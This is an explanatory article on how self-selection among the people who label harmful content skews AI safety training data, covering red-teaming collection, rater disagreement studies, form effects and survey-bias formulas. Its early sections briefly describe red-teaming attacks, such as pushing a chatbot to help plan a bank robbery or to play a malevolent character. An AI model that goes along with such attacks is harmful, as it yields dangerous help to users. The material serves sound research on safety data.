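# How self-selection among labelers shapes AI safety training data

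## How people come to label harmful content for AI training

AI developers teach chatbots and content filters what counts as harmful partly with examples that people write and judge. These people, called labelers, are paid workers or volunteers who write, rate or compare material for training or testing an AI system. Research papers also call them annotators, raters or crowdworkers.

Labelers are not a random sample of any population, because people have to come across the work, choose to take it and pass a test, and they can quit when they have had enough. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) lists labeling violent content, moderating disturbing text and simulating harmful behavior among the jobs on offer. Someone who signs up for weeks of this work may react differently to a slur, or to a request for a poison recipe, than a neighbor would. Anyone who runs such a project or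 judges its results needs to know whether these steps leave a group whose view of harm is narrow and systematically different from that of the public or the model's users.

### What the data consist of

Safety training data come in three main forms, and a single exchange can yield all of them. Suppose that a labeler asks a chatbot for help with planning a bank robbery, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give as an example of a harmful goal. The labeler is red teaming: deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can study the failure and train it away. (The term comes from American war games in which part of the force played the enemy, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, recount.)

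The transcript of that conversation is already useful, since it records an attack and how the model responded. If the chatbot offers two replies and the labeler marks the one with a getaway route as worse than the polite refusal, that choice is a comparison. If someone else reads the transcript and marks it harmful or safe, that mark can help train a filter. A harm label is any judgment that a text, image or response is harmful, or more harmful than another.

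Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model trained further to predict which response people would prefer. It reads a conversation and a candidate reply and outputs a score. For harmlessness, labelers pick the more harmful of two replies, so the developer treats the other reply as the better one, and training pushes its score above that of the more harmful reply. If one reply scores Δ higher than another, the predicted probability that a labeler would prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which gives even odds when the scores are equal and about 88% when the gap is 2.

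Developers can use these scores to train a chatbot or to choose among its replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well. In rejection sampling, the chatbot drafts, say, sixteen replies and sends only the best-scoring ones, with no further training. Either way, developers rely on the scores in place of labelers' judgments in conversations the labelers never saw. Bai and colleagues write that high scores predict what a model's users will prefer "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

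A classifier, which is simpler, learns from texts labeled harmful or safe and estimates how likely a new text is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold above which the system blocks or flags the text. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) lists training such classifiers among the possible uses of its red-teaming transcripts.

Who does the labeling hardly matters for some tasks, but it matters more when the task is subjective. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course that applies survey methods to training data, separates tasks that tend to be objective, such as detecting objects in an image, from tasks that tend to be subjective, such as answering "Is this content harmful?"

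### Anthropic's 2022 collection

Anthropic, which now makes the Claude models, documented its human-feedback work unusually well in two companion papers in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Most of the labelers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and some came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.

Labelers first read instructions that warned of sensitive content, and had to agree to the terms. Their job was to hold an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". Before starting, they typed a short description of the planned attack. The instructions gave a few example topics and asked labelers to be creative, keep to one topic per conversation and avoid obvious profanity. Labelers otherwise chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to stay within their personal tolerance for risk.

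At each turn the assistant produced two replies and the labeler chose the more harmful one. The conversation continued from that reply, so it tended to become more harmful. Showing two replies gave the labeler two chances per turn to catch a failure and produced a ranked pair for the reward model. After about four turns, the labeler rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations, and labelers could then take another task. They did not know which of several versions of the assistant they were attacking.

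The researchers never defined "harmful". Ganguli and colleagues considered the concept too complex and subjective, and relied on each labeler's own judgment. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth about as much as a smaller dataset with heavier checking. That hope is reasonable if the crowd is itself varied, but it makes the definition of harm depend on who is recruited. Without a written definition, there is no standard by which a labeler's sincere choice could be judged wrong, however eccentric the labeler's views.

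The topics of the attacks also depended on who took part, and a reward model can learn little about a harm that no labeler thought to provoke. The models had trained partly on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attack that asked for harmful code, and they thought that more domain experts might have produced some. Anthropic's own staff, probing the models informally, found a type of attack that is missing from the released data, in which the user asks the assistant to play a malevolent character.

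Ganguli and colleagues also ran a smaller review job, in which three people read each transcript in a sample, rated the attack's success on the same scale and tagged its subject. Reviewers could skip a conversation after seeing a preview. The researchers gave this job only to Upwork freelancers, with whom they had closer contact, because reading strangers' attacks seemed riskier than writing one's own. Recruitment was therefore more selective for reviewers than for most of the people who wrote the transcripts.

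### Where people drop out

The target population is the people whose judgments of harm the data should represent, perhaps a country's adults or a product's users. Eckman and colleagues ask what the target population is for data labeling and leave the question open. The labeler pool is the people who supply the labels. People can drop out at five points between the target population and the labeler pool, usually in this order.

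1. Hearing of the work. A person needs an account on the right platform, or has to see the right advertisement. Survey researchers call a failure here a coverage problem: some people had no chance of taking part.

2. Accepting it. Harm projects often run on an opt-in rule, under which only people who agree to see harmful material get it. Money weighs on the decision too. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows Katya, an out-of-work content marketer. She closed the browser tab on her first contact with Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data. Some weeks later, short of money and looking for somewhere to live, she applied. Her tasks did not concern harm, but the same person was outside the pool one month and inside it the next, with no change in her opinions.

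3. Passing screening, which means admitting or removing labelers by location, demographics, test results or agreement with a reference answer. Katya faced an interview with an AI system, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Screening can also come before the invitation: Anthropic in 2022 approached MTurk workers in the United States who held Amazon's "master" qualification. It then spot-checked the writing of the busiest ones, on the conjecture that people who write well and converse interestingly also judge replies well.

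4. Staying. Attrition is the loss of labelers who start the work and then stop. Distress and boredom cause some of it, and employers cause some as well. Bai and colleagues frequently invited red teamers to switch to a parallel task about helpfulness, a humane offer that those most upset by the material had most reason to accept. Katya's first project halted two days after she joined.

5. Surviving aggregation, the step that turns several people's labels for one item into a single training label, for example by majority vote. Eckman and colleagues put the usual number of labels at about three per item. Take a text that 30% of the pool would call harmful. With three labelers drawn at random, the chance that at least two of them call it harmful is 3(0.3)² − 2(0.3)³, or about 22%. For a text that 10% would call harmful the chance is under 3%. The minority took part, and its view still mostly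 vanished. Eckman and colleagues give the case of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority might rate as safe.

In Anthropic's comparisons, the person who held the conversation also chose between the replies, so labelers did not vote. The interface recorded how strongly the labeler preferred one reply, and Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences. They weighted the rest equally, so labelers who did more work had more influence.

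Everyone in the target population has some participation propensity, the probability that they end up supplying labels. Selection bias is the error that arises when this propensity correlates with the labels people would give. For example, a project's harm labels will change if people who find slurs painful leave within the first hour, but will probably look much the same if left-handed people never hear of the project. Weighting counts some labelers' judgments more than others so that the pool matches the target population. It can correct part of the bias, but only for groups that still have someone in the pool.

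### Who does the work now

The open crowd of 2022 is now one of several sources of labels. Eckman and colleagues list crowdworkers, domain experts, researchers and graduate students, and language models, which now supply some of the labels. Developers reach crowdworkers through companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific, which differ in how open they are. Prolific asks people who post tasks to declare disturbing content, while DataAnnotation, Remotasks and Surge AI require employment or identity checks before people can start work, as Qian and colleagues describe.

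Large AI laboratories get much of this labor through vendors. The system card that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models in 2025, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data-labeling services and paid contractors among its sources of training data, along with users who opted in and internal company data. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards* summarizes the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, under which Anthropic sets pay and safety standards in its contracts with data work platforms, not with the workers directly.

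The scale is far larger than in 2022. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. That figure includes people who may never have judged harm. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers. Outside vendors vetted everyone with access, so the vendor, more than the laboratory, often decides who passes screening.

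The press has followed hired professionals more closely than any other group. According to 凤凰网, Mercor says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Such rates widen the pool but still leave it skewed. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job at night, and recent graduates with advanced degrees and no job offers. These accounts concern AI training in general, and most of the work seems to be about professional skill, so they are better evidence of who is available than of who labels harmful content.

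Laboratories also use their own staff and invited specialists. Anthropic says in its *voluntary commitments* that it may use both internal and external red teaming and consult outside experts. OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the policing of online platforms. Later that year, over 2,000 volunteers attacked several companies' models at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Gillespie and colleagues, who report both efforts, point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request. These employees selected themselves earlier, when they applied to a technology company. As a warning, Gillespie and colleagues note that social media platforms that first relied on their own employees to judge content often underestimated the harms that women and marginalized groups faced.

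## Measuring how much the choice of labelers can matter

Who takes part in a project that labels harmful content affects the labels only if people judge harm differently. Researchers have asked many people to rate the same posts, images or conversations, and they find plenty of disagreement. It is harder to say how much of that disagreement is between groups that recruitment could over- or underrepresent. The answer depends on the material and on how the researchers group the raters.

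### Whose judgment counts

Whether a labeler pool is biased depends on the population it is meant to represent. For a project that labels harmful content, that could be the product's users, the people a slur or threat is aimed at, the general public, or specialists. The same pool can represent one of these groups but not another, so calling the labels biased has no definite meaning until the project's designers choose one.

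In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings from Google, two reasonable choices lead to very different labels. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After they dropped 19 raters for careless work, each conversation had 104 ratings instead of the usual handful. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe.

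The company's own trust and safety experts also labeled the conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them: on 30%, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and on 4% the reverse happened. A pool of labelers that always matched the crowd's majority would be unbiased if the model should follow the judgment of people like the crowd, but much too lenient if it should follow the experts. Someone has to decide which group the model should follow, and more data would not settle that.

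People whom the content concerns may also rate it differently from everyone else. In one DICES conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36% of the 25 White raters called this unsafe, against 70% of the 23 Black raters. A majority vote widens the gap. If three raters drawn at random voted on the label, "unsafe" would win about 30% of the time with White raters and about 78% of the time with Black raters. With so few raters, the true gap between the two groups' individual ratings could plausibly be between about 7 and 61 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also chose the conversation as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

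The wording of the question can also change what the ratings measure. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. The ratings for others were consistently higher, by an amount that varied across demographic groups. A project that asks the second question collects labelers' guesses about what its target population thinks, which may be quite different from the labelers' own reactions.

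### Splitting up the disagreement

To measure how much the choice of labelers matters, researchers need to separate differences between people from differences between texts. They usually use a multilevel model, which treats each rating as a sum of several effects. Suppose four labelers rate two texts for harm on a scale from 0 to 10. Ann and Ben belong to group A, and Cat and Dev belong to group B.

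| | Ann (A) | Ben (A) | Cat (B) | Dev (B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| A crude joke | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5 |

The overall average rating is 5. The threat averages 3 points above that and the joke 3 points below. Group A averages 4.5 and group B 5.5, so the group effects are −0.5 and +0.5. Within each group, one labeler averages a point below the group and the other a point above. Ann is the lower of the two in group A, so the overall average and these effects add up to 5 + 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 6.5 for her rating of the threat. She gave it a 7, which leaves 0.5 that the effects don't account for.

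Squaring each effect and averaging over the eight ratings gives its variance: 9 for the texts, 0.25 for the groups, 1 for the labelers within groups and 0.25 for the leftovers, for a total of 10.5. Group membership accounts for about 2% of that total, but most of the total reflects that threats are worse than jokes. The disagreement about a given text has a variance of 1.5, of which group membership accounts for 17%, individual labelers for 67% and leftovers for the rest. Such percentages can be compared between papers only if the researchers divided by the same kind of total.

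Real models estimate the variances from far more people and allow for the noise in each person's average. For yes-or-no labels, they add the effects on an underlying scale and convert the sum into a probability. The leftover part mixes a labeler's settled reaction to a text with momentary slips, and separating the two requires the same labeler to rate the text more than once. These slips are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on labeler disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

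The split between item and labeler variance also depends on how errors are defined. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) fitted multilevel models to a task unrelated to harm, in which four labelers judged whether one sentence followed from another. When they counted a label as an error if it departed from the consensus, the variance was 0.55 between items and 0.09 between labelers, so errors seemed to come mostly from hard items. When they counted a label as an error only if the same labeler rejected it two months later, the variance was close to zero between items and 1.41 between labelers. The reversal is large, but four people are too few to estimate precisely how much labelers vary.

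### Demographic differences

Homan and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to both parts of DICES, which together have 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India. Race alone made little difference after the model accounted for gender, age and education, but combinations of race and gender mattered more. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to rate a conversation safe, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate one unsafe. A project that balances its pool by race and gender separately could therefore still have too few of the people who see the most harm.

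Other results from the same analysis are less reliable. Age had a strong effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. The results section reports fewer "safe" ratings from older raters, while the discussion reports more "unsafe" ratings from younger ones. Some groups are also very small, with ten Indigenous raters and eleven multiracial ones. The model's fixed effects account for 28% to 30% of the variance, but this may not all be due to demographics, because the fixed effects also include the phase of data collection, and the last phase used more harmful conversations.

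In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much demographics explain labelers' disagreement about the same item, the equivalent of the 1.5 in the example above. They used three datasets: DICES; D3CODE, an international collection of offensiveness ratings; and POPQUORN (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), which has about nine ratings per item. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of this disagreement in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Pairs of people from the same group agreed only slightly more often than pairs from different groups. The largest gap was 3.1 percentage points, while overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%.

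Even percentages this small can go with a sizeable bias. Suppose a target population has two equal groups, and 30% of the first group and 50% of the second would call a text harmful, or 40% overall. Group membership explains only about 4% of the variation in these yes-or-no labels, because people within each group disagree so much. But a pool that contains only the first group will put the figure at 30%, and hiring ten times as many people from that group will not correct the error.

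Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked language models to predict the ratings. Telling a model about a rater's background barely helped it predict that person's label, but helped much more with the average label for an item. For models prompted to reason about the rater's background, the mean squared error of the predicted average fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Averaging over many people cancels out individual quirks but not differences between groups. Training data are usually meant to capture such an average, so the difference between group averages matters more to a project that labels harm than how well demographics predict one person's label.

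### Attitudes and experience

Demographic categories are a rough proxy for people's beliefs and experiences. When researchers measure people's beliefs directly, they tend to find stronger associations with how those people label data.

In the first of two US studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people rated 15 hand-picked social media posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English and five with swearing. They then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. People who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so these scores accounted for about 26% (the correlation squared) of the variation in people's average ratings. More conservative people also found these posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.37, or about 14% of the variation.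 Black raters found them more offensive than White raters did by 0.30 standard deviations, which would account for only about 2% of the variation if the two groups were the same size.

The 26% probably overstates how much beliefs would matter in an ordinary labeling job. One of the five posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and the scale of racist beliefs partly measures whether people deny racial inequality, so the rating and the scale overlap to some extent. Averaging over five posts also removes much of the noise in a single label. The second study was closer to normal practice, with 571 posts, 173 people and six ratings per post. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the association was much weaker (a coefficient of −0.13, from a different kind of model and a one-question version of the scale).

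Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but swearing more offensive. In the second study, they also rated posts in African American English as more offensive. Losing conservative labelers would therefore make some kinds of posts more likely to be labeled harmful and others less likely, and a team that tracked only its overall rate of harmful labels might see no change.

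In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues asked 109 MTurk workers to label tweets directed at women. Right-leaning workers marked 41.5% of the tweets as hate speech, compared with 28.9% for left-leaning workers. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, meaning patronizing goodwill towards women, also marked more tweets as hate speech. Left-leaning workers agreed with the researchers' expert labels more often (70% of the time, against 63%). Whether right-leaning workers over-reported hate speech or the experts under-reported it depends on what the labels are meant to measure.

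Raters' experiences also matter, and they don't always make people more sensitive. Kumar and colleagues (2021), as summarized by Homan and colleagues, collected ratings from 17,280 people on more than 48,000 posts from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call a post toxic, while people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to do so. The second group may have grown used to such content, or tolerant people may spend more time where it is common. If such people are also more willing to label harmful content, the pool of labelers will tend to be lenient even when its demographics exactly match the target population's.

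Balancing a pool of labelers by race, gender and age corrects for differences in attitude only to the extent that attitudes vary with those traits. People may take or avoid work labeling harmful content because of how well they tolerate offensive material, whatever their demographic group, so a balanced pool could still have skewed attitudes.

### How much people in the same group disagree

Orlikowski and colleagues have made the most sustained case against reading too much into labelers' demographics. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), they apply an old warning from statistics that what is true of a group on average need not be true of its members. If women rate a kind of post as more harmful on average, that is still a poor guide to how any one woman will rate it.

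In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict individual people's ratings. The models could not do this from demographic profiles alone, but did better when they could learn from each person's earlier labels, linked by an identifier. The researchers thought richer profiles were unlikely to make the demographic approach work. For a project manager, this means that a short trial batch from each labeler is likely to reveal more about that person's standards than a demographic questionnaire. Demographic groups may still differ in their average ratings, which is what matters for selection bias.

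Some studies find little or no difference between groups. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Wojatzki and colleagues (2018) in which 40 men and 40 women judged 400 German statements about women, and the two groups judged hate speech consistently. They also describe a study by Salminen and colleagues (2018) with raters from 50 countries. Average ratings of hatefulness differed between countries, but individuals differed more than countries did. Biester and colleagues (2022) compared men and women on four language tasks and found no significant differences. Those tasks, which included judging sentiment and the similarity of words, are less socially charged than hate speech, so the result is weaker evidence about harm labels. Sap and colleagues studied more charged material and expected White raters to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did,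 but in their first study the two groups did not differ significantly.

Professional training does not remove the disagreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to messages the researchers had written as if from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes, then rated each reply on eight qualities, using a detailed five-point scale for each. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

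That figure may be low partly because the replies were much alike, which lowers the intraclass correlation. But the psychiatrists also applied different standards. One of them gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on whether they made the chatbot's limits clear. In interviews, this psychiatrist explained that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI deserved a high mark. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that this colleague had rated a 4.

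Three psychiatrists are too few to show how opinion divides across the profession, but their disagreement shows that it still matters which experts a project hires. If a project had hired only the stricter psychiatrist, nearly every reply in its data would have been labeled a failure on this point, even though the other would have passed most of them. Expert panels are often this small, so losing one member can change the standard for the whole dataset.

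### Do groups differ most on borderline items?

People seem likely to agree about extreme content and differ over borderline cases. With yes-or-no labels, arithmetic also gives a reason to expect this. Suppose one group is slightly more sensitive than another, by the same amount on an underlying scale for every text. If 50% of the less sensitive group would call a text harmful, perhaps 73% of the more sensitive group would. If 95% of the less sensitive group would, the same shift raises the figure for the more sensitive group to only 98%.

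Some evidence fits this expectation. In the experiment with German statements, men and women agreed most closely on the cases of extreme misogyny. But in DICES, where experts had graded many of the conversations from benign to extreme, Indigenous and White raters differed most on the extreme ones. Homan and colleagues estimate that the chance of an "unsafe" rating from Indigenous raters rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters the difference was only 11 points. DICES had only ten Indigenous raters, so this could be a peculiarity of the sample. South Asian and Latine raters showed a weaker tendency in the same direction, which the researchers call probable but not certain.

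The psychiatrists also disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention deficit disorder. They disagreed more about severe cases than mild ones, and least about moderate cases.

So the data do not support a general rule that differences concentrate on borderline items. This may be partly because "borderline" has two meanings. An item can be borderline because opinion is evenly split, in which case the arithmetic above applies, or because an expert places it between benign and extreme. The crowd may not be split on the items that experts consider borderline, so a project that checks only those items for group differences could miss the largest ones.

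### When the form changes the labels

Two vendors' labelers could mark different shares of the same posts as hate speech, say 27% and 33%, even if the vendors recruit the same kind of people. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) produced a gap of that size without changing the kind of people who did the labeling.

The study recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned them to five versions of a labeling form. In each version, three people labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and only the layout and order of the two questions differed.

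| Layout of the form | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

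The share of hate speech was a quarter higher with one layout than with another. Labelers were randomly assigned to layouts, and the five groups had similar demographics, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the gap. The single-screen layout produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, since it takes the fewest clicks. In the last two layouts, labelers marked less of whatever they looked for second, perhaps because they were tired by then.

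Kern and colleagues also report that the majority labels for individual tweets often differed between layouts. This is weaker evidence that layout affects labels, because each layout's majority came from a different group of three people, and two such groups would disagree about many tweets even if they used the same form.

The experiment undermines comparisons between datasets that differ in their forms as well as in their labelers. It matters less for the studies of political and demographic differences above, which mostly compared people who used the same form. Even in those studies, the form can affect how much a labeler's own view influences the labels. In the tweets study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, workers first chose between "hate speech" and "not hate speech", and then labeled a second set of tweets with a form that offered five kinds of hate speech. The share of tweets marked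 as hateful rose from 41.5% to 68.1% among right-leaning workers and from 28.9% to 45.4% among left-leaning workers. On average, the difference between forms was larger than the difference between political groups, although the change of tweets and the fixed order of the forms may have contributed.

Instructions and pay can also hide people's views. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other workers, and several said they set their own opinions aside because whoever posts a task can refuse to pay for it. One said that task posters are "not looking for my opinion". Another, with long experience and good standing on the platform, felt free to use personal judgment and left tasks that conflicted with it. When workers set their opinions aside, labelers look more alike than they are. Leaving tasks is a form of self-selection that can't be detected from the labels.

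### Error or information

Researchers read all this disagreement in two ways, and the reading they choose determines how much the loss of a labeler matters.

The older view is that each item has one true label and that people who depart from it have made a mistake. Dawid and Skene turned this view into a statistical model in 1979, and Xu and Jurgens trace many later methods back to it. The model starts with a guess at the true labels, estimates how often each labeler gets them wrong, revises the guess by giving reliable labelers more weight, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. This works well when each item has a correct answer and mistakes are mostly independent. Harm data also contains plenty of real mistakes. People contradict themselves, some rush to earn more, and Aroyo and colleagues had to remove about one rater in seven.

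The method measures reliability by agreement. If one labeler recognizes a coded slur that the other four people on the task have never seen, the model will count each of that labeler's correct labels as an error. The more often the labeler is right about the slur, the lower the model's estimate of their reliability will be, and the less influence they will have on everything else.

Supporters of the newer view, which they call perspectivism, hold that disagreement is often information about how people differ, and that a dataset should preserve it. They keep each person's label and train models to predict how opinion divides, or what a particular group would answer. Aroyo and colleagues share this view, and avoid calling differences between raters "bias" because the word suggests something to remove. The psychiatrists' disagreement is a good argument for keeping individual labels. An average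 of their ratings on the chatbot's limits would fall between two standards, each of which a clinician could explain and defend, and might match nobody's judgment.

Perspectivism is hard to apply because nobody can tell from a single label whether the labeler meant it or made a mistake. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two needs more work. Chew and colleagues point out that two labelers may agree regularly because they share a shortcut or learned from the same examples, so consistency doesn't prove a considered view. A filter must also either block a message or let it through, so somebody has to turn a divided opinion into one decision.

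*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) compared the advice of 25 language models on more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas with the answers of ten people per dilemma. When the researchers asked a model about the same dilemma repeatedly, it gave the same advice more than 90% of the time on average, even where people split evenly. The researchers did not trace this consistency to the way developers combine labels, and they do not argue that a chatbot should vary its advice to match public opinion. But a model that advises millions of people pushes them all the same way on questions where they would have differed.

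Most harm-labeling projects need to treat disagreement as both error and real difference of opinion, because their data contain both. The cheapest way to tell them apart is to show labelers some of the same items again, after enough time for them to forget their first answers. If their answers change at random, collecting more labels from the same pool will average out the noise, but if they give the same answers and still disagree with one another, more labels will only repeat the views of the people who stayed in the pool.

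## Calculating the bias from who takes part

A labeler pool is biased when the people most likely to take part are also either more likely or less likely than others to give a certain label. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) takes this argument from survey research and applies it to AI training data.

Their example is a frequent cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. If offered the job of labeling possible bike-lane violations, this person is more likely than most to accept, and more likely to see a violation where others see none. A pool full of such cyclists would report too many violations, even if each of them worked carefully and honestly. A researcher who surveys Americans about whether they have health insurance has the same problem if she hands out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. People there are more likely to get an invitation and more likely to have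 insurance, so the survey finds too few uninsured people.

With harmful content, the correlation could be reversed if the people most upset by the material avoid labeling it. Whether they do has to be measured, but the bias that any given pattern of participation would produce can be calculated.

### The formula

Let π be a person's participation propensity and y the probability that this person would call a given text harmful. The project wants the plain average of y over the whole target population. What it gets is an average that counts each person in proportion to π, because someone who is twice as likely to take part is twice as likely to supply a label. The pool's expected rate is therefore

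average of (π × y) ÷ average of π

Subtracting the population's rate, which is the average of y, gives the bias:

bias = [average of (π × y) − average of π × average of y] ÷ average of π

The part in square brackets is the covariance of π and y. It is positive if the people who are more likely to take part are also more likely to call the text harmful, and negative if they are less likely to. In short,

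bias = covariance of π and y ÷ average of π

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) traces to a 1988 paper by Bethlehem. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives a version that replaces the propensity with a 1 for everyone who took part and a 0 for everyone else. That version is exact for any dataset, however people came to be in it. If some labelers do far more work than others, π can stand for the number of labels each person is expected to supply, and the formula still holds.

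In an invented example, 40% of people are more sensitive than the rest to a certain kind of joke and less willing to label such material.

| | Sensitive | Less sensitive | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Chance of opting in (π) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Chance of calling the joke harmful (y) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| π × y | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.176 |
| Share of the pool | 21% | 79% | 100% |

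The covariance is 0.176 − 0.38 × 0.52 = −0.0216. Dividing by 0.38 gives a bias of −0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. In the population, 52% of people would call the joke harmful, compared with only 46.3% in the pool. If the project took the majority view of a very large panel from the pool, the label would change from harmful to harmless.

With only two groups, a quicker way to calculate the bias is to multiply the gap between the groups' rates by the error in one group's share of the pool. Here the gap is 30 points. Sensitive people are 40% of the population but 21% of the pool, so the error is 19 points, and 0.30 × 0.19 is again about 0.057. This shortcut helps in judging whether a known difference between groups could matter. In the study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, right-leaning workers marked 12.6 points more tweets as hate speech than left-leaning workers. If a pool's political balance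 were off by 20 points, its overall rate of hate speech would be off by about 2.5 points, which is less than the change Kern and colleagues got by rearranging the form.

### Why more labels do not help

Three labelers, the usual number per item, would reach a verdict of "harmful" on the joke 53.0% of the time if drawn at random from the population and 44.5% of the time if drawn from the pool. The choice of pool matters, but with so few votes both figures are close to 50%.

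The next table gives the chance of a "harmful" verdict for panels of different sizes, to show whether a bigger panel would fix this problem.

| Labelers per item | Drawn from the population | Drawn from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 44% |
| 101 | 66% | 23% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 1% |

As a project adds labelers, chance matters less and the result approaches the majority view of the group they came from. With 1,001 labelers from this pool, the project would almost always get the wrong answer. Even unlimited labels from the pool would miss the population's rate by 5.7 points, about the typical error of a random sample of 77 people.

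Meng's main result describes this trade between quantity and quality. The error of an average is the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the data cover, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how much they differ. The correlation ρ, taken across the population, is between whether people take part and how they would answer. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero in a large population, but nothing keeps it there when people select themselves.

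Even a tiny ρ can make a large sample much less accurate. Using a survey from before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual margin of error leaves out this bias and shrinks as the sample grows, so more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

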